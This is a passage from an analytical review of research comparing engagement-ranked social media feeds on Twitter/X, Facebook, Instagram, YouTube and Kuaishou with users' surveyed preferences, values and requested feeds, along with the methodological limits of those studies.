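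Some of the gap may also come from users seeing more posts from the other political side. More than three-quarters of the participants leaned left, and 16% of the political posts in their engagement feeds leaned right, compared with 8% in their reverse-chronological feeds. For right-leaning participants, the share of political posts that leaned left was 21% in both feeds.

Many of the additional right-leaning posts may have come from accounts the participants did not follow. In the French audit, far-right posts were about four times as common among the posts recommended to left-leaning volunteers as among posts from accounts they followed. An engagement-ranked feed limited to followed accounts might therefore have a smaller political gap, or none.

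The survey could also have widened the gap. Participants answered the preference question last, after rating how angry a political post made them and whether it was hostile. Those questions may have made them notice faults they would have overlooked while scrolling. The engagement feed's political posts were angrier, so this would have lowered those posts' ratings more. But people prompted to think about a post may also give a better account of what they want. Answering the same questions about some twenty posts is also tiring, and the attention checks would not catch everyone who had stopped thinking carefully.

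The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter's users as a whole. Of the participants, 53% were under 35 and 56% were Democrats, compared with 33% and 43% of frequent Twitter users in a large national survey from 2020. The increases in partisanship and out-group animosity held for both left- and right-leaning participants. This is some reassurance about the content results, but it doesn't show whether a representative group would have the same gap in preference.

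The algorithm also influenced the study's baseline, the reverse-chronological feed. People often follow accounts they discovered in the ranked feed, and authors learn to write what the algorithm promotes. Both processes probably make a reverse-chronological feed more like an engagement-ranked one, so the study may understate how much engagement ranking has changed what people see. The long-run effect of engagement ranking on satisfaction is less clear, since it may also help people discover accounts they come to value.

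The study provides moderate evidence that users valued the political posts in Twitter's ranked feed less than those in the chronological feed. It provides weaker evidence that engagement prediction caused the difference, because the two feeds also differed in other ways.

The audit does not test whether users value posts less as a platform pushes engagement higher, because each participant had only one engagement-ranked feed. The closest evidence is a comparison within that feed, where Milli and colleagues found no significant difference in preference between posts near the top of the ten and posts near the bottom. But all ten had already ranked above a much larger pool of candidates, so their predicted engagement may have varied too little for a decline to show.

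### A feed rebuilt from the answers

Milli and colleagues also used the survey answers to build a third feed for each participant. They pooled the posts from the two original feeds, ranked them by the participant's answers and kept the top ten, breaking ties at random. This analysis was exploratory, meaning they had not registered it in advance.

The rebuilt feed scored 1.1 SD higher on stated preference than the reverse-chronological feed. A higher score was inevitable, because the feed was ranked using the same answers that were used to score it. The average participant had about 18 distinct posts in the pool and said "yes" to nearly two-thirds of them, which left about 11 wanted posts for ten places. The ranking therefore mostly removed posts that people did not want.

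The table shows how the content changed relative to the reverse-chronological feed, in standard deviations (SD). The middle column is a rough estimate of the effect of drawing posts at random from the pool. It is half the engagement feed's effect, because about half of the pool came from that feed and half from the reverse-chronological one.

| Outcome | Engagement feed | Random draw (estimate) | Rebuilt feed |
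|---|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 | +0.24 | +0.11 |
| Partisanship | +0.24 | +0.12 | +0.04 |
| Hostility towards the side opposed to the author's | +0.24 | +0.12 | +0.05 |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 | +0.13 | +0.10 |
| Happiness felt by the reader | +0.12 | +0.06 | +0.44 |
| Feelings about the reader's opposing side | −0.17 | −0.09 | −0.10 |

The rebuilt feed was much less angry, partisan and hostile than the engagement feed. But more than half of each drop would probably have occurred if posts had been drawn at random from the pool, because it included calmer posts from the reverse-chronological feed. Users' answers account for the rest. Their clearest effect was to raise happiness far above its level in either original feed, but they did not improve how readers felt about the other side.

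The drop in hostility came almost entirely from having fewer posts that attacked the reader's own side. The share of political posts attacking the other side barely changed, at 34% in the engagement feed and 33% in the rebuilt one, so participants were not rejecting divisive posts in general. A left-leaning user, for example, might remove a post mocking Democrats and keep one mocking Republicans. The rebuilt feed also contained fewer political posts from the other side, which explains most of the fall in partisanship.

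This is the opposite of what Agan and colleagues found for race on Facebook, where the ranked feed favored people's own group more than their ratings did. Milli and colleagues suggest that political loyalty may be a more deliberate preference than racial favoritism, in which case asking people to reflect will not remove it from their feeds.

The researchers also tested a version of the feed that subtracted half a point from any post hostile to its author's political opponents. A hostile post the user wanted still ranked above a harmless one they were indifferent to, so the penalty mostly broke ties. It cut the share of political posts attacking the reader's political opponents to 17% without lowering the feed's preference score.

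That result suggests that a platform could show much less hostility without making users less satisfied, but the survey was too coarse to establish this. Someone who loved a savage political joke and mildly liked a picture of a dog would have answered "yes" to both. Replacing the joke with the picture would not have changed the score, though the user might have minded the change.

A real platform would have to predict people's answers before showing them the posts, and some of its predictions would be wrong. It would also have far more than 18 posts to choose from. Milli and colleagues point out that users might welcome civil posts from their political opponents, which may have been scarce in a pool where the engagement algorithm had chosen half the posts.

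Later work avoids the circularity of scoring a feed against the answers used to build it. In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants compared a baseline feed with one built from interviews about what they wanted. They preferred the interview-based feed 48% of the time and the baseline 29% of the time. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) examines users' broader values rather than single posts, using the X feeds of 715 Americans.

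## Feeds compared with users' declared values and chosen criteria

People can rate only a few posts in a survey, so researchers have also asked people what they value in general and checked whether their feeds reflect it. Epstein and colleagues did this in September and October 2024 with 715 American users of X, recruited with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. They found that X's ranking tended to promote posts expressing values that users ranked low. Other researchers have built feeds from what people ask for and compared them with the usual ones.

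### Matching posts to values

Epstein and colleagues used a list of 19 basic values that the psychologist Shalom Schwartz developed and that researchers have tested in many cultures. The values fall into four groups:

- Self-transcendence covers caring for others, equality, tolerance and protecting nature.
- Conservation covers security, tradition and obeying rules. It has nothing to do with the environment.
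- Openness to change covers independence and novelty.
- Self-enhancement covers achievement, power and wealth.

In Schwartz's theory, people everywhere recognize all 19 of these values but rank them differently. Each participant completed a survey that showed their own ranking.

A language model then labeled the values in the posts, which is difficult because people often disagree about which values a post expresses. *Whose Values?* (2025) describes the model. The team collected 32,370 judgments from 1,079 people on 5,211 posts to train it. The model adjusts its labels to the individual reader, and people agreed with its labels more than they agreed with each other.

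Epstein and colleagues used a browser extension to collect each participant's For You feed, which X ranks, and their Following feed, which contains posts from accounts they follow. They compared the two to estimate which values made a followed account's post more likely to appear in the For You feed. The comparison excluded posts from accounts the participant didn't follow, so it measures how X selects from accounts that users chose.

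The ranking gave its largest boost to posts expressing conservation values, which include rules, social order and tradition (regression coefficient 0.133). It gave a smaller boost to posts expressing openness to change (0.034), and demoted those expressing self-enhancement (−0.036) and self-transcendence, which includes caring for people (−0.054).

Epstein and colleagues then compared these results with each participant's own order of values. They used a rank correlation, which is 1 when two orders are identical, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. The values in posts by followed accounts matched participants' own values fairly well, with an average correlation of 0.30 and no difference between parties. The values that the ranking promoted had a slight negative correlation with participants' own, at −0.15.

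For two of the 19 values picked at random, a correlation of 0.30 means that, roughly 60% of the time, the accounts a person follows post more about the value that person ranks higher. A correlation of −0.15 means that the feed's ranking favors that value roughly 45% of the time.

The results differed by party. The table shows average correlations with participants' own values:

| | Democrats | Republicans |
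|---|---|---|
| Values the ranking promoted | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| The same, in a replication | −0.20 | +0.04 |
| Values users thought it promoted | +0.03 | +0.16 |
| Values in posts they liked | +0.25 | +0.22 |
| Values in posts they reposted | +0.41 | +0.28 |
| Values in posts they replied to | −0.07 | +0.06 |

The preregistered replication produced a similar result for Democrats and a small positive correlation for Republicans. X's ranking therefore seems to have been somewhat at odds with Democrats' values and roughly neutral towards Republicans'.

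The correlation can be negative without the For You feed being full of values its users rejected. Suppose that 30% of the posts by accounts a user follows express caring, and that 27% of the posts X selects from them do. The ranking has demoted caring, but more than a quarter of the selected posts still express it.

The party gap could come entirely from differences between Democrats' and Republicans' values. The regression pools all users' feeds, so the order of promoted values appears to be the same for everyone. A ranking that favors tradition over nature will match the values of people who care more about nature less closely, even if X treats both parties identically. The feeds also date from the last two months of a presidential campaign, when posts about law and security may have drawn more attention than usual.

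### Likes, reposts and replies

To explain the mismatch, Epstein and colleagues analyzed 961 likes, reposts and replies that 149 participants made in the 24 hours after the extension collected their feeds. Members of both parties mostly liked and reposted posts that matched their values. The posts they replied to matched less well, and Democrats' replies leaned slightly towards posts that clashed with their values.

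Only 6.8% of these actions were replies, or about 65 across both parties. The figure of −0.07 for Democrats is close to zero and based on a few dozen replies at most. The data are suggestive evidence that people reply to different kinds of posts from those they like, but only weak evidence that Democrats prefer to reply to posts they object to.

Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from the university's AI institute, describes the research much more broadly. It states that people engage more with posts they disagree with than with posts they agree with. The data suggest the opposite, since more than nine-tenths of the recorded actions were likes and reposts, which matched users' values. The article also claims that a feed drifts further from what people care about as the algorithm gets better at reading their behavior. This would be a case of decline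 under optimization, but the researchers did not compare better and worse versions of the algorithm.

Epstein and colleagues propose that a feedback loop causes the mismatch. In their account, Democrats reply to posts that clash with their values, X gives predicted replies a large weight, and the ranking therefore shows them more such posts, which draw more replies. The researchers measured how users' values correlated with the ranking and which posts users replied to, but not the loop. They recorded the replies after collecting the feeds, so those replies cannot have shaped the feeds, although they may reflect older habits. The researchers say that the explanation needs a causal test with more data. A direct test would randomly assign some users to stop replying to posts they object to, then compare the two groups' feeds a few weeks later.

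Another possible explanation the study offers is that the ranking favors posts that are popular across X. The posts with the most likes, reposts and replies tended to express values closer to those of Republicans, so Democrats could see more posts that clash with their own values, whether or not they reply to them.

X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, has given some support for the role of replies. In a post reproduced in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he wrote that predicted replies had been the largest contributor to users seeing ragebait, meaning posts designed to provoke anger. He added that X had recently multiplied the weight on predicted replies by 15 for posts by friends, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. He gave no data. If he is right, the 2024 results may no longer describe the feed, and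 X fixed much of the problem by changing how it weighted engagement while still using it to rank posts.

### Whether a clash with someone's values makes a post unwanted

The headline of the research team's general-audience article in Fast Company Middle East, *Why social media algorithms feed you posts you dislike*, goes beyond the data. Epstein and colleagues did not ask participants whether they disliked the posts or would rather have seen others.

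A values survey measures people's principles for living, which are only loosely related to what they want to read. People may therefore welcome a post that clashes with their values. Someone who ranks tradition near the bottom may still enjoy a post about a village wedding, and someone who cares deeply about tolerance may want to see an intolerant post so that they can answer it or know what other people are saying. Epstein told 404 Media that he suspects many people care about seeing a range of views and engaging across divides, which may not be among the 19 values, though he said he had no data on this.

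On average, both Democratic and Republican participants thought the ranking slightly favored their own values. They may not have noticed what X was doing, or they may have judged the feed by something other than the values its posts expressed. When Milli and colleagues asked about each post directly, participants slightly preferred the engagement-ranked posts to the chronological ones overall, though not among political posts.

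These results are therefore evidence of a shortfall against the baseline of followed accounts only if people want posts that match their values. One way to check is to let users choose which values their feeds should favor.

### Feeds reordered by chosen values

Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, gave X users a slider for each of Schwartz's values, running from −1 (show less) to 1 (show more). The language model GPT-4o scored every post from 0 to 6 on each value. The system then ranked the posts by the sum of these scores, weighted by the slider settings. X's own algorithm uses a similar weighted sum, but of predicted user actions.

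Suppose a user gives caring a weight of 1 and wealth a weight of −0.5. A post about a neighbor's fundraiser scores 5 for caring and 2 for wealth, for a total of 4. A stock tip scores 0 for caring and 6 for wealth, for a total of −3. The fundraiser post goes to the top even if the user would be more likely to click on the stock tip.

In the second experiment, 47 people could adjust all 19 sliders. Their settings had an average correlation of 0.39 with their personal values, so people's values only partly predict what they ask to see. Some of the difference may come from mood or from the posts available.

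The reordered feeds contained more posts expressing values of every kind, but self-transcendence and openness to change gained about three times as much as conservation and self-enhancement. Epstein and colleagues had found that X's ranking promoted conservation most and demoted self-transcendence. Together, the studies suggest that X's ranking demoted some of what users would request. But the two studies had different participants, and sliders with names like "Caring" and "Equality" may encourage people to choose what sounds admirable.

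Jahanbakhsh and colleagues also found that pleasure and novelty were the most prominent values in participants' existing For You feeds. They take this as support for the view that engagement ranking favors individualistic values, but they had no unranked feed for comparison, and X may contain many posts about pleasure and novelty regardless of ranking. Epstein and colleagues did compare ranked feeds with unranked ones, and found that the ranking raised openness to change much less than it raised conservation.

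Jahanbakhsh and colleagues used Kendall's tau to compare the 188 reordered feeds, four for each of the 47 people, with X's original order. Tau is the share of post pairs that two feeds put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Identical feeds score 1, and a feed and its reverse score −1. The average was 0.06, which means that the reordered and original feeds had about 53% of pairs in the same order, barely more than the 50% expected by chance.

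The near-zero tau does not establish the researchers' conclusion that current algorithms fail to reflect the values users want to see, because a different order is not necessarily a better one. Sorting the same posts alphabetically would probably also give a tau near zero. X had already selected all of the roughly 210 posts in each comparison. Tau compares only how the two systems ordered those posts, so it does not measure whether X chose good ones.

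Jahanbakhsh and colleagues tested whether people could recognize their reordered feeds, but not whether they preferred them. Participants saw the top 20 posts from each version of their feed side by side, without labels, and tried to pick the version that followed their slider settings. Those who had moved one slider chose correctly 73% of the time, and those who had moved more chose correctly 62% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The sliders' effect was therefore visible but often subtle.

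An earlier experiment suggests that how people rate such feeds may depend on what researchers ask them. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compares recommendations based on what people actually wanted with ones based on what they ideally wanted. People were more likely to follow the first kind and enjoyed the content more, but the second kind left them feeling better off and more willing to pay for the service and use it again. A platform might therefore choose a different system if it asked people whether their time had been well spent instead of measuring clicks or enjoyment.

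### Feeds built from a description

Sliders restrict people to a fixed list of values, so *Social Media Feed Elicitation* let 400 people write a description, in their own words, of the feed they wanted. Half then answered questions from a language model about the feed's purpose, its topics and the style of posts they liked. The other half received written guidance on the same points and wrote a second description on their own. A language model built a feed from each description, using up to 20,000 posts from Bluesky, a social network that lets users create their own feeds.

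The interview helped people notice what they had left out. One participant asked for live scores and sports news and got mostly soccer. When the interviewer asked which leagues they cared about, the participant named American football, basketball, baseball and mixed martial arts, and they liked the second feed much more.

Participants preferred the interview-based feeds to those built from their own first descriptions by 48% to 29%. Neither feed used engagement, so the result shows that an interview can improve a request but doesn't show whether a requested feed is better than an engagement-ranked one. Written guidance made little difference, with 33% preferring the second feed, 28% preferring the first, and most of the others having no preference.

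The interview-based feeds had a similar but smaller advantage in ratings of individual posts. People liked 56% of the posts in these feeds and disliked 22%, compared with 50% and 28% in the baseline feeds. Some of this advantage may come from people guessing which feed was which and favoring the one they had worked harder on.

The interview may also have raised people's standards. Interviewed participants rated their baseline feeds lower than the other group rated theirs, though both groups had created those feeds in the same way. The researchers suggest that thinking harder about what they wanted made people more exacting. If so, the divergence a study finds between engagement and stated preferences may depend partly on how much it asks participants to reflect.

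Even after an interview, people disliked more than a fifth of the posts in feeds made to their own specifications. Some found these feeds repetitive, and others received irrelevant posts because few posts in the pool met all their requirements. A larger pool would probably help, and engagement data might too, since it can show which posts on a requested topic other people found worth reading.

### Young adults as feed designers

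*Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) compared feeds that people designed with one ranked by engagement, using data from 20 Americans aged 19 to 24. In the first survey, participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and interact with any they liked. They then saw eight different posts of the same types and divided ten coins among them, giving more coins to the kinds of posts they wanted in an ideal news feed.

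Participants gave significantly more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but they did not interact significantly more with reliable sources. This is the imperfect correlation that critics of engagement describe. However, the two tasks used different posts, which may explain some of the mismatch.

In the interviews that followed, each participant chose one of three fictional users, such as an 18-year-old with no fixed politics, and arranged a feed for that person from 15 posts. The researchers compared the result with a feed that ranked the same posts by their original engagement on Facebook, using a measure of overlap that gives more weight to the top of the list. The participants' feeds overlapped with the engagement feed even less than randomly ordered feeds did. This is stronger evidence of conflict than a tau near zero, because it means participants tended to move the most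 engaging posts down.

The design made such a conflict likely. Kim and colleagues deliberately mixed fact-checkers and science magazines with conspiracy pages and highly partisan ones, and they asked participants to name the values that should guide the feed before arranging it. They used fictional users to reduce the pressure on participants to look good, but what a person thinks an 18-year-old ought to read may be a poor indicator of what that person wants to see. The engagement feed was also the same for everyone, whereas a real platform predicts what each user will do.

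Most participants were, unsurprisingly, happier with the feeds they had just made. Four of the 20 made feeds close to the engagement feed. Two did so on purpose, reasoning that a company would want to keep people on the site. The other two wanted trustworthy posts but did not know which outlets were reliable.

Participants kept political disagreement in their feeds, which mixed left-leaning and right-leaning sources about as much as the engagement feed did. One participant deliberately put Fox News and CNN next to each other. At least for these participants, a post from the other political side was not necessarily unwanted, which is another reason not to assume that a post that conflicts with a user's values is a bad recommendation.

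The study cannot show how common the gap between coins and behavior is, because Kim and colleagues excluded people who did not have one. Of the 38 eligible people who completed the survey, 34 qualified, but the test was easy to meet. It counted anyone who interacted with a low-quality post and then gave that type of content one coin or none. A person who spread ten coins evenly over eight posts would have given most of them one coin, so a single click on a partisan post could be enough to qualify.

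### Reflection while watching

The studies so far asked people to state their preferences in a single sitting, away from their normal browsing. In *Compass*, Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested a browser extension that asks for preferences while people watch YouTube Shorts, YouTube's feed of short videos. For example, if someone watches several gaming clips and then dislikes one, Compass may ask whether they want to avoid gaming videos. It then removes videos the user wants to avoid and inserts some they have asked for. It also plays and likes requested kinds of video in a background tab so that YouTube's algorithm recommends more of them.

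Fifteen people used the system for up to five half-hour sessions over ten days. Eight had the full version and seven had a simpler one. Users of the simpler version could write the same kinds of preferences, but they had to open a separate page to write them and to tell the system to act on them again. Videos matching something the user had asked to see made up 49% of the feed with the full version and 20% with the simpler one.

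Both groups had a system that tried to follow their requests, so this gap measures the value of continual prompting and automatic adjustment, not the difference between a requested feed and an ordinary one. Some of the gap was inevitable because only the full version inserted videos directly, 107 in total. The simpler version's feeds started much lower but improved faster from one session to the next, so a longer study might have found a smaller gap.

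The study did not clearly show that seeing more of the videos they requested improved people's experience. People with the full version reported significantly more control over their feeds. They also rated their time as better spent, but that difference was not statistically significant. With only seven or eight people in each group, the study could easily have missed a real benefit, and Barua and colleagues describe their results as suggestive.

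With the full version of Compass, requested videos made up 49% of the feed but 59% of the viewing time, so people seem to have spent longer on each of them than on the other videos. Here, what people asked for also held their attention. Compass relied partly on YouTube's existing algorithm, which it steered by imitating a user who watched and liked the kinds of videos people had requested. An algorithm that learns from engagement can therefore serve stated preferences to some extent, if that engagement reflects them.

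## What platforms' own surveys and long experiments found

Companies can survey viewers about individual posts on a scale that no outside researcher can match, and they can run randomized experiments on what millions of people see. Five of the seven platforms at a workshop that Cunningham and colleagues wrote up in 2024 already used surveys about individual items. But the companies decide which results to publish, and most published figures come from staff evaluating systems they built. Leaked documents, mainly from Facebook, show some of what companies chose not to publish.

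### Turning a few answers into a score for every video

Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, uses a questionnaire to ask viewers whether they are satisfied with the current video. It appears on about 0.5% of video views, and fewer than 2% of those viewers click on it, according to *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026). That is at most one answer for every 10,000 views, so the platform has to predict what people would have answered about the other videos.

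In January 2026, Meta described how it uses surveys for Facebook Reels, a feed of short videos. Each day it randomly selects some viewing sessions and asks viewers, "To what extent does this video match your interests?", which they answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Meta converts the answers to yes or no and gives some answers more weight to correct for differences in who receives the survey and who responds. It then trains a small model to predict a "yes".

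Most of the model's information comes from predictions the ranking system already makes about what the viewer will do. Suppose people often finish a certain kind of prank video but rarely like it, and most of those surveyed say it doesn't match their interests. The model will learn to give a low score to other videos with the same pattern of predicted behavior, including videos nobody has rated.

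*Retentive Relevance*, by Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, describes how a Meta team added predicted survey answers to the ranking formula for an unnamed video feed. The survey asked people how likely they were to come back to the platform for more posts like the one they had just seen. A video gets a fixed bonus if the predicted chance of a positive answer is above 76%. If the chance is below 38%, the video loses points in proportion to the shortfall. Scores for videos in between don't change.

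The table shows how this could work with a bonus of 0.10 and a penalty of half the shortfall. These two values and the scores are invented.

| Video | Original score | Predicted chance of a positive answer | Adjustment | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prank | 1.12 | 18% | −0.10 | 1.02 |
| Football highlights | 1.05 | 50% | 0 | 1.05 |
| Guitar lesson | 1.00 | 80% | +0.10 | 1.10 |

The adjustments reverse the order of the three videos, but a prank video with a high enough original score would still rank first.

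The predictions are also rough. One platform at the 2024 workshop reported a typical correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers. If half of all videos would get a good rating, and the model splits all the videos into a better half and a worse half, a correlation of 0.2 means that 60% of the better half would get a good rating, compared with 40% of the worse half. This is useful to a platform that ranks billions of videos, but the model will often be wrong about how a particular person would rate a particular video.

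### What Meta's 48.3% means

Meta reports that when its earlier rules for guessing people's interests identified a video as a match, the person agreed only 48.3% of the time. The survey model raised this share, known as precision, to 63.2%.

Meta also gives two other measures. Recall, the share of true matches that a method finds, rose from 45.4% to 66.1%. Accuracy, the share of all guesses that are right, rose from 59.5% to 71.5%. Together, these figures imply that users rated about 39% of the surveyed videos as a match, which makes it possible to reconstruct roughly what happened to every 1,000 of them:

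| Per 1,000 rated videos | Old rules | Survey model |
|---|---|---|
| Identified as a match | 369 | 411 |
| Correctly identified | 178 | 260 |
| True matches missed | 215 | 133 |

The old rules were barely informative. Picking videos at random would have given a precision of about 39%, and guessing that no video matched would have been right 61% of the time, slightly more often than the rules were.

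The 48.3% is the share of the rules' positive guesses that were correct, not the share of all Facebook Reels videos that interested the people watching them. Meta does not explain what the rules were or how much they influenced the feed. Social Media Today compared the old precision with the new accuracy when it reported that the recommendations' "alignment" with users' interests had risen from 48.3% to more than 70%. The 39% is also hard to interpret, because Meta does not disclose which answers on the five-point scale it counted as a match.

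The improvement is also weaker evidence against engagement data than it may seem, because the survey model's main input is predicted engagement. Much of the information about what interested people was therefore already in their behavior, and the survey answers were used to train the system to interpret it.

### When Meta and Kuaishou changed their feeds

Better predictions do not guarantee a better feed, so companies also run A/B tests, which randomly assign users to the old or new version. The table shows three tests of adding predicted survey answers to an existing ranking system.

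| Feed | Length of test | Users' ratings | Behavior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Reels | Not stated | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.84% | Total engagement +5.2% |
| Two feeds at Kuaishou | 7 days | "Satisfied" +0.9% and +0.5%, "dissatisfied" −0.7% and −1.1% | Watch time +0.6% and +0.5% |
| The unnamed feed in *Retentive Relevance* | 14 days | No survey result given | Likes +0.17%, sessions per user +0.03% |

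A session is one visit to the app, so the last figure measures retention. The increase is tiny, and its margin of error (±0.026) is almost as large. On the same feed, "not interested" responses fell by 2.6% and reported content by 1.36%. *USM* (2024) describes another survey model whose launch cut reports by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%.

In the Facebook and Kuaishou tests, users gave better ratings to a feed that took predicted survey answers into account than to the feed they had before. This supports the claim that the earlier feed fell short of an available alternative. Most of these measures improved by around 1% or less. Meta reports much larger gains on Facebook Reels, but it gives no margins of error and does not define "total engagement".

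Engagement also rose in all three tests, so the old rankings must have left room to improve both engagement and ratings. The claim of decline under optimization is about what happens to ratings when a platform pushes engagement close to its limit, which these tests can't show.

The published tests may also understate how often satisfaction and use conflict, because companies rarely launch changes that reduce use. Suppose engineers try 100 changes that improve ratings, and half of them also reduce visits. If the company launches and writes about only the other half, outsiders will read 50 reports of improved ratings and none of reduced visits.

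Other results are hard to assess because companies do not define what they measured. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (Chang, Montazer and colleagues, 2026) reports that a new model for YouTube Shorts raised the company's main "viewer enjoyment" metric by 2.67% in a 14-day test, but does not say what goes into that metric. The model gives each video separate scores for how much of it people consume, how actively they respond, and whether the response is positive or negative. Videos that people liked and videos they disliked differed greatly on the last score but hardly at all on consumption. The researchers leave the score for active response out of the final ranking because a strong response is evidence of enjoyment only if it is positive.

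### Videos on topics that people asked for

Instagram now lets users see and edit a list of the interests it has inferred from their activity. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta built the system. A language model proposes interests in plain words, such as "reality TV", and the system checks them against what the user has watched. If the user deletes "reality TV" and adds "painting", the system looks for painting videos, raises their ranking scores and reserves a few places near the top of the feed for them.

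When 393 users reviewed 7,261 of these inferred interests, they rated about 88.5% as accurate. The most common reason for rejecting one, given for 41% of rejections, was that they had viewed such content without being interested in it. If the same proportions apply throughout, about 5% of the listed interests were wrong because what users viewed didn't reflect what they wanted. This kind of error may be more common in the rest of Instagram's data, since the system lists only interests for which it has found enough supporting activity.

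Guo and colleagues also compared videos that matched a user's declared interest with other recommended videos shown to the same group of people. Viewers liked 11.55% of the matching videos and 9.90% of the others. Using the content feedback controls, they gave positive feedback 6.44 times as often as negative feedback on matching videos and 2.95 times as often on the others. But they spent 10% less time on each matching video and were 1.6 percentage points more likely to skip it within three seconds.

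Ranking purely by likes would therefore favor the videos people had asked for, while ranking purely by viewing time would favor the others. Guo and colleagues call the reception mixed and present these figures as descriptive, since they did not randomly assign the videos. The matching videos may have had less viewing time simply because they were shorter. An automated judge also rated about 13% of a sample of them as not fitting the interest they were supposed to match.

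However, viewers spent 26% more time on the matching recommendations than on videos they found by searching, and liked them 1.9 times as often. Someone who searches for a video has asked for it even more explicitly, so low viewing time alone doesn't show that people didn't want a video, because they may have found what they needed and left.

The researchers ran randomized tests, but these mostly measured whether the requested videos reached the user. Turning off the parts of the system that find and promote those videos reduced same-day delivery by 33.5 percentage points. The paper does not report whether users who received more of the videos they requested were more satisfied or visited more often.

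### How a ranker distorts the data it leaves behind

The ranking system could also have created part of the gap in viewing time. Because requested topics get a boost, a painting video needs a lower predicted viewing time than other videos do to enter the feed. The requested videos in the feed will then have shorter viewing times on average, even if people would watch painting videos in general for as long as others.

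To see how large this effect can be, suppose a platform has 100 posts to choose from, and users value most of the engaging ones and few of the rest. The platform shows every post that is engaging or that it predicts users will value, and its predictions are perfect.

| | Users value | Users do not value | Share valued, all posts | Share valued, posts shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engaging | 40 | 10 | 80% | 80% |
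| Not engaging | 10 | 40 (hidden) | 20% | 100% |

Across all 100 posts, users are four times as likely to value an engaging post as an unengaging one. But a researcher who surveys users about only the 60 posts in the feed will find they value every unengaging post and only 80% of the engaging ones. The researcher might wrongly conclude that engagement is a sign of poor content. Real platforms add scores together instead of using an either-or rule, and their predictions are much less accurate, so the distortion is usually smaller.

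If a platform ranks by engagement alone, almost everything in the feed is highly engaging. Engagement then varies little, so its correlation with users' ratings will look weaker than it is across all posts. Kuaishou's questionnaire has a similar problem because it appears only after someone has watched seven seconds or half of the video, so nobody rates the videos they skip immediately. Bakhshi and colleagues avoided this by surveying people at random, regardless of whether they had watched or skipped the video, but they could still ask only about videos that the ranking system had chosen.

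The same caution applies to their finding that survey answers had little statistical dependence on likes, shares or other engagement, with a score below 0.15 on a measure called mutual information. Rare actions score low on this measure however informative they are. On its standard scale, an action that people take on 1% of videos cannot score above about 0.08, even if it perfectly identifies the videos that would get a certain answer. The low scores are therefore weak evidence that engagement and stated preferences are unrelated.

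A platform can avoid these problems by showing some posts chosen at random, or by changing the ranking for a random group of users and comparing them with other users.

### "Bad for the world"

Facebook did both correlational and experimental research when it began asking users in 2020 whether posts were "good for the world" or "bad for the world". An internal analysis quoted by Cunningham and colleagues found that posts with very high reach, especially the top 1–2%, had more "bad" ratings and fewer "good" ones than average. This alarmed some employees, according to *Facebook Struggles to Balance Civility and Growth* (Roose, Isaac and Frenkel, *The New York Times*, 2020).

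This correlation may be distorted in the same way as the example above, since Facebook also ranked posts by quality. Viral posts could also get worse ratings because of who sees them. A post about a local charity may reach only the charity's supporters, while a viral post reaches many people who dislike the person who wrote it.

The experiment that followed is stronger evidence. Facebook trained a model to predict which posts users would call "bad for the world" and moved those posts lower in the feed. Roose and colleagues report that the change made objectionable posts less visible, but that people also opened Facebook less often. An internal summary described the results as good except for the drop in sessions, so the team tried a second version that demoted a larger set of posts less strongly. This left more objectionable posts in the feed but did not reduce sessions or time spent, and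 Facebook approved it.

A Facebook spokesman told the reporters that the company never changes the feed solely because of the effect on time spent, and that their sources had no authority over such decisions. But the internal summary directly links the drop in sessions to the decision to try a weaker version.

The episode shows that a company can act only partly on its survey results to keep people visiting, but not necessarily that people were visiting for posts they didn't want. A person can believe that celebrity gossip or a vicious political joke is bad for the world and still want to see it. Participants in the 2024 workshop had often found that people answer differently when asked whether they like a post and whether it is good for the world. Former employees have also claimed that Facebook chose the "good for the world" question because the answers correlated with its existing measures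 of misinformation. If so, the question served partly to justify demoting posts that the company already wanted to demote.

Surveys about what people want for themselves have also surprised companies. In *Ranking by Engagement*, Cunningham distinguishes low-quality content, such as clickbait and scams, from what he calls sensitive content, such as nudity, bad language and partisan posts. He writes that sensitive content often keeps people coming back, and that platforms have been disappointed to find that users say they feel fairly positive about it. Some of the posts that Facebook demoted as "bad for the world" may therefore have been ones that people both engaged with and wanted.

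Facebook also tested signals closer to the user's own experience. In 2020, it added predictions of whether users would say a post was "worth your time" to its ranking of political content, and views of misinformation fell by 12% over 15 days. In research from 2022, its ranking used predictions of which posts people would dismiss by clicking the "X" in the corner. Ratings of whether posts were worth people's time rose by 3.3%, and viral inflammatory content fell by 8–10%. Cunningham and colleagues, who list both results, do not give the effects on sessions.

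### Experiments that lasted months or years

The best evidence for engagement ranking comes from long-term holdout groups. Several platforms told the workshop that they had kept some randomly chosen users on chronological feeds for months or years. Those users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it, and the difference persisted.

Some of these results are public. When Facebook gave users a partly chronological feed in 2018, their time on the site had fallen 3% after ten days and was still falling when the experiment ended. Twitter had maintained a group of users with chronological feeds since 2016, and they saw about 38% fewer posts a day than other users. Facebook and Instagram users also spent less time on the apps when researchers gave them chronological feeds around the 2020 American election.

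These experiments are much larger and longer than any survey study of feeds, and their results are hard to reconcile with the idea that engagement ranking mainly shows people things they do not want. Jonathan Stray, who also co-wrote the workshop paper, said in Tech Policy Press' *Ranking Content on Signals Other Than User Engagement* that ranking by engagement is not universally bad for users.

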